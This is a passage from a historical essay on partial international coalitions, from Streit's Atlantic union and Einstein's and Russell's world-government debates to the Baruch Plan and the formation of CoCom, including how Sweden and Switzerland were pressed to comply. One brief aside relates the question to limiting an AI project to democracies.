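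The third objection came from universalists, who wanted every nation in a world government from the start. They feared that a federation of some powers would push the rest into an opposing bloc and make a world war more likely. The Campaign for World Government's *Union now for peace or war?* (1941) was subtitled "the danger in the plan of Clarence Streit".

Streit replied that the League would remain open to everyone, and that the nucleus would state in its constitution that it meant to grow peacefully to include all peoples. He also warned against hostility towards the Soviet Union, which could drive it into partnership with Germany, Italy and Japan. Yet an outsider had little reason to trust a promise of future membership from a bloc that already outweighed it. Streit expected democracies excluded from an English-speaking union to react by forming combinations of their own, and he gave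 no good reason why dictatorships excluded from a democratic union would react more calmly.

### The United Nations and the Atlantic convention

American officials planning the post-war order considered federation and rejected it. According to Stella, a secret 1943 draft of the United Nations Charter treated cooperation among governments and federation as the only two basic forms. Streit's supporters objected that the world could have both, as he had originally planned, with a federation of democracies inside a universal organisation.

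The planners chose cooperation, and the United Nations began in 1945 with the Soviet Union as a founding member. Keeping the rival powers in one body required giving each of the five permanent members of the Security Council a veto, which left the UN unable to force any of them to do anything. Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and the federalists who met at Montreux in 1947 disagreed about whether a world government should then start without the Soviet Union.

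In 1949 the new Atlantic Union Committee revived the idea of a nucleus, this time for the North Atlantic. Its president was former Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts. The committee wanted a convention of the seven countries that had sponsored the NATO treaty: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Seven was well below Streit's minimum of twelve founders, and the list left out all of Scandinavia.

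NATO was an alliance of the kind Streit had called inadequate, and its twelve founders included Portugal, then a dictatorship. Stella quotes Theodore Achilles, the treaty's main drafter at the State Department, as doubting that NATO would have existed without *Union Now*. But Achilles supported Atlantic federation, and the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the communist takeover in Prague gave governments enough reason to sign. The book may have shaped what some officials hoped the alliance would become, but it was probably not the main reason governments wanted one.

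Congress finally passed a resolution for an Atlantic convention in 1960. By then the aim was to explore closer cooperation, and the resolution committed nobody to a federation. Delegates from the NATO countries met in Paris in January 1962 and called for a "true Atlantic Community", with a plan to follow within two years. Their governments did not act on the proposal.

The convention probably failed because the delegates attended as private citizens and could not commit their governments to anything. NATO also already provided the protection that might otherwise have persuaded voters to accept a common government. Some accounts instead blame President Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly kept supporters of federation out of the American delegation. But Johnson was only vice president when the convention met, and he and the Speaker of the House chose the delegates jointly. They did not exclude federalists,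 since Will Clayton, a leading member of the Atlantic Union Committee, co-chaired the delegation.

### A partial federation that grew

Six European states went further toward union than the Atlantic countries were willing to go. In May 1950, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed a common authority over French and West German coal and steel, open to other European countries. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined France and West Germany in the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952. Its High Authority could tax and fine companies directly, so in those two industries the Community resembled Streit's union more than a league.

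Britain refused to take part because France wanted every participant to accept the principle of a common authority before negotiations began. The six went ahead without softening that principle. In 1960, Britain and six other countries founded a looser rival, the European Free Trade Association. A year later, Britain applied to join the six, who by then had also formed the European Economic Community. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, vetoed its entry in 1963 and again in 1967. Britain did not join until 1973, along with Denmark and Ireland.

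The British case is good evidence that a partial regime can win over a large holdout, even one with a rival body of its own. Britain changed its mind largely because the six were growing faster and their market was becoming more important to British exporters. The case also shows how much the admission rule matters, since France alone could not have kept Britain waiting for a decade under Streit's majority vote.

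Later enlargements followed the order Streit had hoped for. Greece, Spain and Portugal joined in the 1980s after their dictatorships fell, and eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004. In each case the prospect of membership gave new democratic governments a reason to keep up their reforms, though it did not by itself bring down the old regimes.

Still, the comparison with Streit's nucleus is limited, because the Community included from the start the country its founders feared most. Schuman wanted to make war between France and Germany impossible, so a coal and steel authority without West Germany would have been pointless.

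The Community also started with two industries, while Streit wanted to merge five major fields of government at once. When the six tried to add a common army, the French parliament rejected the treaty in 1954. The members offered to admit only European states. They turned away Morocco in 1987 and never tried to recruit the Soviet Union. Their success is therefore a poor guide to whether a nucleus could attract a hostile major power.

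### A concert of democracies

The idea came back after the Cold War in a weaker form. In 2004, the American foreign-policy scholars Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay proposed an organisation of about 60 democracies, which could act as a group within the United Nations. The Princeton Project on National Security, led by John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter, backed a "Concert of Democracies" in 2006. Its members would work through existing institutions where possible and act on their own where those failed. John McCain called for a similar league in his 2008 presidential campaign.

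These were leagues in Streit's sense, since governments would keep their sovereignty. The philosopher John Davenport went further in 2018 and proposed a body with more than 40 founding members from every inhabited continent, an elected legislature and executive, and a small standing force. The wider membership meets Orwell's objection but loses much of the cohesion Streit thought a nucleus needed. India and South Africa, for example, abstained in March 2022 when the UN General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

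Critics such as the Italian political theorist Daniele Archibugi would rather make the United Nations more democratic than build a separate club of democracies. Stella, by contrast, argues that gatherings such as the Summit for Democracy, which President Joe Biden first hosted in December 2021, only combine democracies' power, when federation was meant to change how they use it.

The summit also showed how hard it is to decide which countries count as democracies, a question that anyone limiting an AI project to democracies would have to settle too. Biden invited about 110 governments, including those of Iraq and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but left out Hungary and Turkey, both NATO allies. Pakistan was invited but declined. A few days before the summit, the government of China, which was not invited, published a white paper arguing that China was already a democracy.

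## Should a world government have begun without the Soviet Union?

Streit would have kept the Soviet Union out of his federation until it guaranteed a free press and allowed an opposition. The atomic bomb left less time to wait. In August 1945 only the United States had the bomb, but the Soviet Union was likely to build its own within years, and many supporters of world government wanted to establish one before then. They had to decide what to do if Joseph Stalin refused to join.

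### The Baruch Plan

The United States made the first offer on 14 June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for controlling atomic energy to a United Nations commission of twelve states. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would take charge of the world's uranium and thorium and manage every plant able to produce material for a bomb. It would license and inspect safer work, such as research reactors. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would know enough to recognise cheating. Inspection would also be easier, because any dangerous plant in other hands would be plainly illegal.

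Most of this came from a State Department report of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer largely shaped, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and an end to the Security Council veto in atomic matters, so that no permanent member could block a penalty against itself. He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate.

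The order of the steps favoured the United States. Governments would first agree on the controls, put them into operation and set the punishments. The Americans would then stop making bombs, dispose of the ones they had and hand over everything they knew about production. Until then, the United States would keep its weapons, but the Soviet Union would have to open its uranium deposits and atomic sites to foreigners. Baruch defended this order by arguing that no country would give up a winning weapon for words alone.

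Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. That would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) uses Stalin's files to describe the Soviet side. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that the delegation's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then got Stalin's approval to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Molotov also attacked Baruch's plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's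 proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had no prospect of being adopted, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history.

Better terms might not have changed the result. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. He also thought Stalin understood that President Harry Truman would keep the American weapons, so a plan that put American disarmament first might have failed in Washington instead.

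### Einstein's partial world government

Albert Einstein wanted a world government, which went far beyond atomic inspection. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that in 1945 he suggested the United States and Britain invite the Soviet Union to write the first draft of a world constitution. In 1947 he set out a plan for what to do if Moscow refused, in an open letter, *To the General Assembly of the United Nations*, and an essay for The Atlantic, *Atomic War or Peace*.

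Einstein would have started by strengthening the United Nations. The General Assembly would rank above the Security Council and stay in permanent session, and citizens would elect its delegates. Member governments would then make the Soviet Union a real offer of security, including guarantees against being permanently outvoted. Einstein thought the Americans had not yet made such an offer. They had shown no interest in Soviet security and refused to promise not to use the bomb first.

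Einstein thought that if the Soviet Union and its allies still stayed out after every sincere effort to include them, the other countries should form a partial world government without them. It would have to cover at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas, which he thought would make its members strong enough to give up military secrecy.

Members would pool their armed forces and keep only local police. Einstein wanted to mix the troops and station them away from home, as the Austro-Hungarian Empire had done with its regiments, so that they would be less loyal to any one country. He hoped to limit the world government to security, and he would not have let members secede, though he admitted that this risked civil war.

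He wanted several safeguards to reassure the Soviet Union:

- It could join at any time on completely equal terms.
- It would suffer no penalty for staying out.
- Its observers could attend every session at which members drafted laws or decided policy.
- Members would keep no military secrets.
- The government would never act as an alliance against the rest of the world.

Unlike Streit, Einstein would not have limited membership to democracies. He thought rivalry between sovereign powers caused most of the tension, and that the United States and Russia would be at odds even if both were capitalist. The only political condition he set for members was that citizens elect their representatives by secret ballot. He expected Soviet leaders to resist a world government while they could still prevent it and to adapt once it existed, but he still saw "great peril" in starting without the Soviet Union.

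### Could the safeguards have worked?

The two-thirds threshold would have made the United States indispensable. By common estimates it had around half of the world's manufacturing just after the war, so no group could have reached two-thirds without it. Together with Britain, Canada and western Europe, it probably could have reached the threshold without the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders would then have faced a body built around American industry and armed with the world's only atomic bombs. The strength that let its members be open would also have made them more frightening.

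A world government without the Soviet Union would have found it just as hard to avoid acting as an alliance. It would have had to defend its members, and the Soviet Union was the only outsider strong enough to attack them. Einstein replied that a government with such varied interests would be less likely to start a war than any single state, and he wanted it to keep atomic bombs only to deter an atomic attack. But it would still have had to plan for a war against the Soviet Union.

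Observers and open military records could have eased that suspicion by showing Soviet officials how members meant to use their forces. But they would also have let the Soviet Union study the members' weapons without showing its own. Einstein accepted this partly because he expected the Soviets to build a bomb soon anyway, and they tested one in August 1949. Congress was unlikely to agree to such openness, since in 1946 it had passed a law that cut off even Britain from American atomic secrets.

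The world government would have stayed open to the Soviet Union, but Einstein wrote that representatives must speak for the people rather than for any government. Although the Soviet constitution of 1936 promised a secret ballot, voters usually had only one approved candidate, so deputies elected this way would have met Einstein's condition only formally. If the founders had enforced it, the Communist Party would have had to risk its power to join.

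The promise not to penalise outsiders also weakened the reason to join, as the absence of tariffs does in Nordhaus's climate club. A Soviet government that believed Einstein's promises could have stayed outside, safer from attack and with its army intact, whereas joining would have meant giving up its army permanently. The safeguards were therefore better suited to preventing a war between members and the Soviet Union than to persuading it to join.

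Nobody tried Einstein's plan, but NATO is a rough comparison. In March 1954, five years after the alliance began, the Soviet government offered to consider joining it. The United States, Britain and France rejected the offer as a ploy. West Germany joined in May 1955, and within days the Soviet Union and its allies founded the Warsaw Pact. The Soviet offer slightly supports Einstein's belief that Moscow could adapt to a body it had failed to prevent, but the founding of a rival pact better fits his warning about alliances.

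### Russell's alliance

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell also thought that only a world government with a monopoly of major weapons could prevent another great war. He was willing to begin without the Soviet Union, but wanted to use the threat of force to bring it in. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, traces how his position developed. In April 1947 Russell told the House of Lords that if the Soviets would not agree to atomic control, the question would arise of how much coercion was right. In an article that November, "Still Time for Good Sense", he called on the United States to organise a "Grand Alliance" of all states willing to accept something like the American plan. He expected the alliance would soon include the whole world except Russia and its satellites, and that its members could then put enough pressure on Russia to make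 it agree.

Russell thought time was short. In an October 1947 lecture in Amsterdam, reported in Papers Past's *Europe's Fate in New War*, he predicted that if war came after Russia had a store of atomic bombs, Russian troops would occupy western continental Europe and America would bomb it. In a pamphlet that year, he argued that if diplomatic pressure failed, war was inevitable sooner or later, and that an early war would be less destructive, especially if many countries supported the United States.

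Lackey argues in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* that this amounted to a call for preventive war. Perkins disagrees in *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"*, arguing that from 1945 to 1947 Russell supported war only if the Soviets defied an ultimatum, and that he thought they would probably give in.

That defence doesn't work for 1948. In May Russell wrote to the psychoanalyst Walter Marseille that he had wanted an alliance to threaten Russia with war unless it joined and allowed inspection. He added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war" (quoted in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*). Blitz treats such letters as expressions of private feeling rather than policy. But if Russell expected the threat to fail and still wanted to make it, he was no longer mainly trying to get Russia to join.

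Marseille had also sent Einstein his paper on enforcing world peace. Einstein replied that it was better to show Russia that it would gain nothing from aggression and that membership had advantages. He wrote that Russia would then probably join "without compulsion", according to the letters quoted in History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR*.

### The letters of November 1947

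Einstein and Russell had already argued over this with each other. Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which campaigned to warn the public about the bomb. He offered to have the committee reprint Russell's "Still Time for Good Sense" if Russell made some changes, and he marked six passages A to F. Blitz found the marked pages in Russell's archives and matched them to Einstein's comments. The full text of Russell's answer of 24 November is in *BRACERS Record Detail for 76414* (1947).

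| | Russell's article | Einstein's comment | Russell's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The American plan deserved support, and Moscow rejected the inspection it needed | The terms were unequal, and so many Westerners could upset Russia's internal balance | Open to changes, but inspection must stay |
| B | Moscow expects to be able to win an atomic war within a few years | Printing this would make a preventive war more likely | He meant that Russia expected a defensive war, and the policy is the same |
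| C | America should lead a Grand Alliance | Play down American leadership, and if Russia stays out, found a world government with central military power | Without American leadership, smaller powers would be too frightened to act |
| D | The alliance would soon include everyone except Russia and its satellites | Call their absence temporary | No objection |
| E | Members should put pressure on Russia | Appeal to its self-interest | No specific answer |
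| F | Atomic control would train people for international government | Its inspectors could not be the nucleus of a world government | No objection |

Russell was willing to call Russia's absence temporary, so he shared Einstein's goal of including it, but they disagreed about why it had refused. Einstein thought the Soviet government was frightened and faced unequal terms, and that better terms might win it over. Russell had distrusted that government since visiting Russia in 1920, and he regretted having favoured appeasement of Germany before 1939. He told Einstein that the only hope of peace "lies in frightening Russia" and called conciliation useless.

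Russell and Einstein also had different founding bodies in mind. In Russell's alliance, the United States would lead and keep its own forces. Einstein would have required it to hand those forces to a common government, a far greater demand on Washington. Russell had a strong case for American leadership, since only the United States could have brought together two-thirds of the world's industry. But American leadership would also have made Soviet leaders less likely to believe the new body was not directed at them.

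The American monopoly lasted four years without bringing the Soviet Union into any system of atomic control, and it gave Stalin a reason to hurry his own programme. This only partly tested Russell's idea, because Washington never issued the ultimatum he wanted.

Russell changed his mind in the early 1950s. Blitz points to the Soviet retreat over the Berlin blockade in 1949 as evidence that Moscow did not want a world war. Russell himself cited Stalin's death in 1953 and the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in 1954. In 1955 he and Einstein issued an appeal to all governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Joliot-Curie, a French Communist physicist, signed it too.

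### The Soviet scientists' reply

Four prominent Soviet scientists answered Einstein's open letter in the Moscow magazine *New Times* in late 1947. They were Sergei Vavilov (president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences), Alexander Frumkin, Abram Ioffe and Nikolai Semyonov. Einstein's committee printed their letter with his response as *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists* (1948).

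Vavilov and colleagues described world government as a cover for the world supremacy of capitalist monopolies, above all American ones. They argued that the Soviet people had fought off foreign armies to keep their independence, and Einstein was asking them to give it up voluntarily. They thought his fallback plan of founding the government without the Soviet Union was even worse, because it was much the same as what open supporters of American power wanted, whatever Einstein himself intended.

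The scientists were not free to say anything very different. A few weeks earlier Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest associates, had called world government "a slogan specially aimed at the Soviet Union" in a report quoted by *Notes by the Way* (1947), a British socialist column. Vavilov's brother, the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, had died in a Soviet prison in 1943. The letter is therefore better evidence of the government's position than of the four men's own views.

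The suspicion was still reasonable. The Soviet Union and its allies could count on about six of the 55 votes in the General Assembly. Yoder's *The United World Federalists* cites an American editor who pointed out in 1948 that the League of Nations had excluded the Soviet Union, then admitted it, then expelled it. The editor added that if the Soviet Union lost its veto, an American-led majority might vote to legalize an atomic attack on it.

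Einstein replied that he understood this distrust, given the West's hostility to the Soviet state since the revolution. He also saw advantages in a socialist economy. But he thought socialism alone would not stop states from fighting, and he found it odd that people who opposed anarchy in economic life would defend it between countries. This was a good argument for a government that included every country, but a weaker answer to the objection to starting without the Soviet Union, which would then have faced a much larger power with still no government over them both.

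Green (2003) writes in *Albert Einstein* that Western rulers, by contrast, tended to see world government as a communist plot. In 1946, the former American diplomat Sumner Welles warned against joining a "World Union of Soviet Socialist Republics".

### The Montreux formula

Shortly before Einstein published his letter, more than 400 federalists from over 20 countries met at Montreux in Switzerland, according to Democracy Without Borders (2022). In the World Federalist Movement's *Montreux Declaration* (1947), they called for a world government that would have its own armed forces, raise its own taxes and enforce its laws directly on individuals. It would also own atomic development and other discoveries "capable of mass destruction".

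The declaration's first principle was headed "universal membership", but its text required only that the government be open to all peoples and nations. An open government can start before everyone has joined. The declaration set no minimum number of members and had no provision for a major power refusing to join.

The declaration also accepted regional federations as steps towards world government, provided they did not become an end in themselves or risk "crystallising into blocs". But it named no one to decide when that had happened, and Moscow might have seen a west European federation as a bloc even if its members saw it as a step towards world government. Einstein's observers and open records would at least have given outsiders something to check.

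The delegates recommended two routes. One was to amend the UN Charter, but Moscow could veto any amendment. The other was a world constituent assembly, which would meet by 1950 and submit a constitution to governments, parliaments and peoples. The second route could begin without Stalin's consent, but nobody could campaign for it freely in the Soviet Union. An assembly met in Geneva at the end of 1950, but hardly any of its delegates were elected.

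### The United World Federalists

In the United States, five groups merged in February 1947 to form the United World Federalists (UWF). The cause was briefly popular, according to Yoder's history. Membership grew from about 18,000 at the merger to 45,000 by 1949. By 1948, sixteen state legislatures had asked the federal government to support a world federation, and Connecticut's voters endorsed the idea that year by 130,548 to 11,467. In 1949, 22 senators and more than 100 representatives sponsored a resolution to make world federation an aim of American foreign policy.

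At first the UWF insisted on including the Soviet Union. Its first general assembly dissociated itself from anyone who would exclude that country or "welcome her unwillingness to join". The UWF's president, Cord Meyer, argued that nobody could tell whether Soviet policy was aggressive or defensive until the United States publicly supported world government. So an offer could be worth making even if Moscow was likely to refuse, because a refusal would be evidence of its intentions.

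In *World Government*, the American socialist Hal Draper (1949) agreed with the goal but thought it already obvious that a totalitarian state was the one kind that could not join a federation. Stalin would have to give up his army and the secret police's armed forces, let foreign inspectors examine the whole economy and allow a world government to arrest Soviet citizens. The UWF expected membership to spread democratic ideas in Russia. Draper replied that the Kremlin would refuse for that very reason, since those ideas would threaten it much as Streit's offer to the German people would have threatened Hitler.

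He also found a contradiction in the UWF's fallback. Its members argued that a federation without Russia would merely tighten one side's alliance, yet they were prepared to accept one if Stalin turned them down. In a pamphlet that the UWF itself published, the lawyer Grenville Clark warned that such a federation was as likely to bring on a war as to prevent one. Einstein had at least proposed safeguards against this danger.

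Draper thought Russell's plan was more realistic, but only because it amounted to world conquest. Draper wanted a western European union independent of both Washington and Moscow, but conceded that the existing governments there would not form one because they depended on American money. Middle powers that rely on American chips have a similar problem today.

In 1950 the United World Federalists (UWF) reaffirmed that a federation should be universal. That year, patriotic societies told a Senate committee that the UWF was subversive, and state legislatures began to withdraw their endorsements. The Korean War began in June. In 1951 the UWF endorsed a partial federation in case the Soviet Union could not or would not take part, and a year later it agreed to cooperate with the Atlantic Union movement.

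The UWF adopted Einstein's fallback, although Washington had never made the sincere offer that was supposed to come first. A State Department official had told a UWF meeting in 1950 that the Soviet Union had never had any intention of joining a federation acceptable to democrats. He may have been right, but without an offer, a partial federation would have been hard to distinguish from the existing Western alliance.

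The UWF had about 40,000 members in 1951 and 17,000 five years later. Yoder blames its leaders for losing their distinctive message by answering accusations of disloyalty with anti-communism of their own. Most of the decline in membership came after the change of policy, but so did several years of McCarthyism. The Korean War would also have made it hard to persuade Americans to share a government with Stalin.

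### Federation or collective security

Andreas Bummel, a longtime campaigner for a world parliament, has come to share part of Draper's view. Writing for Democracy Without Borders on the 75th anniversary of the Montreux meeting, he called it a "delusion" to think that a world federation could have included Stalin's Soviet Union, because such a federation has to guarantee human rights and follow democratic practice, which an authoritarian government can't accept. Bummel thought a collective security system might have been possible, and he supports cooperation with governments of every type on disarmament and other urgent problems.

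As with Streit's union, a dictatorship would have had to give up less under a treaty on one subject than under a federation. But Stalin also refused the Baruch Plan, which was closer to such a treaty. Inspectors with free access to the country would have threatened his secrecy almost as much as elected deputies. In 1987 the Soviet Union did accept foreign inspectors at its missile sites, under a treaty with the United States. By then it had tens of thousands of warheads and a leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was already loosening controls at home.

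## How did CoCom form, and how were the neutral countries brought in?

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was a closed coalition of Western governments that operated from January 1950 until 1994. Its members had a secret, unwritten agreement to deny communist countries weapons and the machines, materials and technology that could help them fight a war. Much of its early trouble came from neutral countries. Sweden and Switzerland made many of the goods that members had stopped selling to communist countries, and both refused to join.

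### The talks of 1949

In March 1948 the United States, acting alone, began requiring American companies to get a licence to export to any European country. The controls would achieve little if western Europe sold the same goods to the communists, so the United States asked the governments receiving aid under the Marshall Plan, its programme for rebuilding Europe, to adopt similar controls. American officials negotiated with each government separately until mid-1949, when they concluded that they needed a joint arrangement, according to the CFEP Drafting Group's *The Consultative Group* (1955), an internal American study.

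Britain and France had already started their own talks, and in January 1949 they met in Paris with Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland. Siegbert (1949), an American aid official in London, reported that the British had handed out a list covering 101 of the 161 items Washington wanted to control. Britain and France had kept the American and British zones of Germany out of the meeting, partly because they thought the others would speak less freely in front of an American. Several governments feared that the communist countries would treat controls as economic warfare, and wanted to act discreetly. But Poland already knew about the British list and had practically asked for a copy during trade negotiations.

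In October 1949, the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium formed a Consultative Group to set policy. In January they agreed to create CoCom as its working committee, and the committee soon took over most of the Group's role. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, dates the members' entry as follows, up to 1953:

| Joined | Members |
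|---|---|
| January 1950 | United States, Britain, France, Italy, Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg |
| Early 1950 | Norway, Denmark, Canada, West Germany |
| 1952 | Portugal |
| 1953 | Japan, Greece, Turkey |
| 1980s | Spain, Australia |

The United States did not always decide who joined. In Eloranta and Ojala's collection *East-West Trade and the Cold War* (2005), the historian Jacqueline McGlade describes how Denmark, Belgium and France pressed for Japan's admission from 1951, against American resistance. The United States gave way in 1952. Japan then helped the Scandinavian members oppose restrictions on ships and fishing.

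### Lists, vetoes and exceptions

CoCom kept three lists. The first covered weapons and the second nuclear materials and equipment, and members rarely argued about either. The third covered industrial goods with military uses, such as jet engines, machine tools and, later, computers. This industrial list had three grades:

- List I goods were under embargo, so members could sell them to communist countries only with CoCom's permission.
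- Members could sell List II goods in limited quantities.
- Members could sell List III goods freely, but had to report the sales and check how buyers used the goods.

The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. By early 1954, the three grades together held about 450 items, including, according to McGlade, Chinese hog bristles and the plastic Bakelite. That August, a year after the Korean armistice, members cut the total to about 250.

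Every decision had to be unanimous, so Luxembourg could block a new restriction that the United States wanted. American officials sometimes responded by isolating the last government to object, so that all the others could press it together. The CFEP Drafting Group still considered the rule indispensable because it protected each member's sovereignty.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request a one-time exception at CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris. Any member could refuse. By the 1970s the United States, which was reputed to be the strictest member, was making about half the requests, probably because American companies led the market in computers.

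Members also needed to stop goods from reaching the communist bloc through a third country. They set up a system of import certificates, in which the buyer's government promised that the goods would enter its territory and come under its export controls. The seller's government could then ask for proof of delivery. The system had a gap if a large trading country outside CoCom refused to issue certificates.

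### Why there was no treaty

The Office of Technology Assessment doubts that CoCom's members ever put their basic agreement in writing. Some European governments that the United States approached questioned whether the embargo was legal, and publicity might have forced some members to leave. A treaty would also have let parliaments debate the embargo, at a time when the Communists were winning about a quarter of the vote in France.

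CoCom's members disagreed even about whether to publish what it controlled. In May 1951 the American government wanted to release details to convince the Senate that America's allies were taking action. According to a State Department circular (1951), France strongly objected because publication could affect its coming elections and its talks with the Soviet Union. Britain would agree only if List II stayed secret.

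Secrecy made it easier for governments to take part, but it left CoCom without legal force. Members had no obligation to follow its decisions, and CoCom could not punish those that didn't.

### American aid and the Battle Act

The United States supplied the penalty that CoCom lacked. The Marshall Plan law of 1948 already allowed it to refuse aid that would add to Soviet military strength. In October 1951, Congress went further with the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, usually called the Battle Act. Under the act, a country that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc would lose American aid unless the president found that stopping the aid would clearly harm American security.

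No country ever lost aid under the act, but presidents could waive the penalty, so this doesn't show that every ally followed the rules. If CoCom had approved a sale as an exception, the president could cite that approval as a reason to continue aid. The government had to report each waiver to Congress, naming the country, the goods and their value. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this publicity may have discouraged some sales.

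The threat to cut aid was strongest at the start. In 1949, western Europe received $6.3 billion in American aid, while its trade with eastern Europe (exports plus imports) came to only $1.8 billion. By 1955, aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and trade had risen to $2.5 billion. More than three-quarters of the remaining aid was military, so cutting it would have weakened the armies the United States was counting on to resist the Soviet Union.

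The CFEP Drafting Group credited shared security aims and American diplomacy more than aid. Its members were American officials judging their own government's policy, so they had reason to prefer that explanation. But they admitted that aid had only suppressed the Europeans' commercial interests, which were returning as aid declined.

### Why the neutrals mattered

Sweden and Switzerland had come through the Second World War with their industries intact. Jensen-Eriksen (2019) explains in *No room for neutrality?* that their sales could damage the embargo both by supplying the communist countries directly and by giving CoCom's European members a reason to resist controls on goods the communists could buy elsewhere. CoCom had good evidence of this leakage. In the early 1950s, for example, Czechoslovakia tried hard to import through Sweden and Switzerland what it could no longer buy from CoCom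 countries. During the Korean War, the European neutrals accounted for about half of all non-communist exports to communist Europe.

Both governments argued that joining CoCom would violate their neutrality. They could have restricted their exports without breaking international law, but publicly joining one side's embargo would have made them look like members of its alliance.

Threatening to cut aid gave the United States little leverage over Sweden and Switzerland. In the spring of 1951, the Special Committee on East–West Trade's *Trade Between the Soviet Bloc and Sweden and Switzerland* noted that Switzerland received no direct Marshall Plan aid. Sweden had received loans and some conditional grants, but did not plan to ask for direct financial aid in the coming year. Both countries needed American materials and technology, so the United States pressured them by withholding supplies.

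### Sweden gives way

Sweden first tried to satisfy the United States without joining CoCom. In late 1949, it extended its export controls to goods on the American lists. In the Eloranta and Ojala collection, Niklas Stenlås and Mikael Nilsson report that American officials told the Swedes their controls worked better than those of many CoCom members. But in May 1950 the American ambassador in Stockholm, Matthews (1950), complained that Sweden had given only "vague assurances" about how it would apply the controls, and that it was still selling ball bearings to eastern Europe. Matthews also found the British reluctant to press Sweden. Their ambassador seemed more interested in settling a dispute over the Freja mines, even if the settlement increased strategic exports to Czechoslovakia.

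The United States had begun to withhold or delay export licences for Sweden that April. After the Korean War broke out in June, orders from Swedish companies also received lower priority. In October, the Swedish government agreed to stop companies from re-exporting Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union, but the United States also wanted limits on exports of Swedish-made goods.

Its main target was SKF, which made ball bearings and sent a quarter of its exports to eastern Europe. American officials said they had found SKF bearings in Soviet tanks in Korea. SKF answered that the bearings might have come from a factory in East Germany that it no longer controlled, or even from the United States. But it feared an American blacklist. It estimated that the embargo covered 90% of its eastern exports, and it offered to give up all of those sales except orders it had already accepted. The Swedish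 Foreign Ministry thought the company had gone too far, since CoCom's own members had not yet fully applied the embargo to bearings.

On 15 June 1951 Dag Hammarskjöld, a senior Swedish official who later became secretary-general of the United Nations, reached an unofficial understanding with the American ambassador, Walton Butterworth. Sweden would not re-export American strategic goods, would avoid selling its own strategic goods to communist countries if possible, and would keep the embassy informed. In return, the Americans let a Swedish trade agreement with the Soviet Union run until it expired in 1952.

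The Swedish government could still say that it belonged to no embargo. It told companies to refuse orders for listed goods unless it approved the sale, and to give a shortage of materials or factory capacity as the reason. Sweden also gained by complying, because in 1952 the United States made it eligible to buy American military equipment, which the Swedish arms industry needed to keep up with other countries.

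The arrangement lasted until December 1967, when the Swedish government stopped following CoCom's lists. It knew that a forthcoming book by the economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson would reveal its role, and an election was due the next year. American officials responded by examining Swedish licence applications more slowly. They offered faster treatment to companies that promised in writing to follow American re-export rules, and so began dealing directly with companies they had previously controlled through the Swedish government.

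### The Swiss negotiations

Switzerland had less trade to lose, since Eastern Europe accounted for about 5% of its foreign trade in 1951. But selling to both sides helped the Swiss show that they were neutral, and they hoped the eastern markets would recover.

Like Sweden, Switzerland offered partial measures. It introduced import certificates and promised to keep strategic exports at a "normal" level, so that its companies would not profit from the business CoCom members gave up. This satisfied the British and French governments, but the Americans wanted more. In March 1951, a British minister told Parliament only that talks with Sweden and Switzerland were continuing and had been useful, according to Hansard (1951). In April, the Americans blocked 40 Swiss requests for imports from the United States. Switzerland tightened its export controls in June and invited an American delegation to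 Bern.

The talks began on 2 July. Harold Linder led the American side and Jean Hotz, head of the Swiss commerce division, led the Swiss. In a telegram of 3 July from the American minister in Bern, Patterson (1951), Linder reported that the Swiss wanted to allow about $5 million a year in new sales of embargoed goods, a figure based on their exports in 1949 and 1950. They also wanted to fulfil existing contracts, which would add about $6 million in 1951. The Americans calculated that together these sales would bring exports that year to about twice the supposedly normal level and nearly four times the 1947–48 level.

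The Swiss figures also left out all the goods on the original List I. In a second telegram, which Patterson (1951) sent the next day, Linder said the Americans had replied that they could not accept an offer when they could examine only part of it. The Swiss called a full embargo "impossible" for a neutral country. When the Swiss asked about the American goods they were waiting for, Linder said he could not recommend licences for them under the circumstances. His delegation thought this firmness had shaken the Swiss.

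On 23 July, Switzerland and the United States reached the Hotz-Linder agreement, which they never signed. Switzerland would ban exports of List I goods in principle and allow only "essential" sales. The United States gave up its demand for a complete ban.

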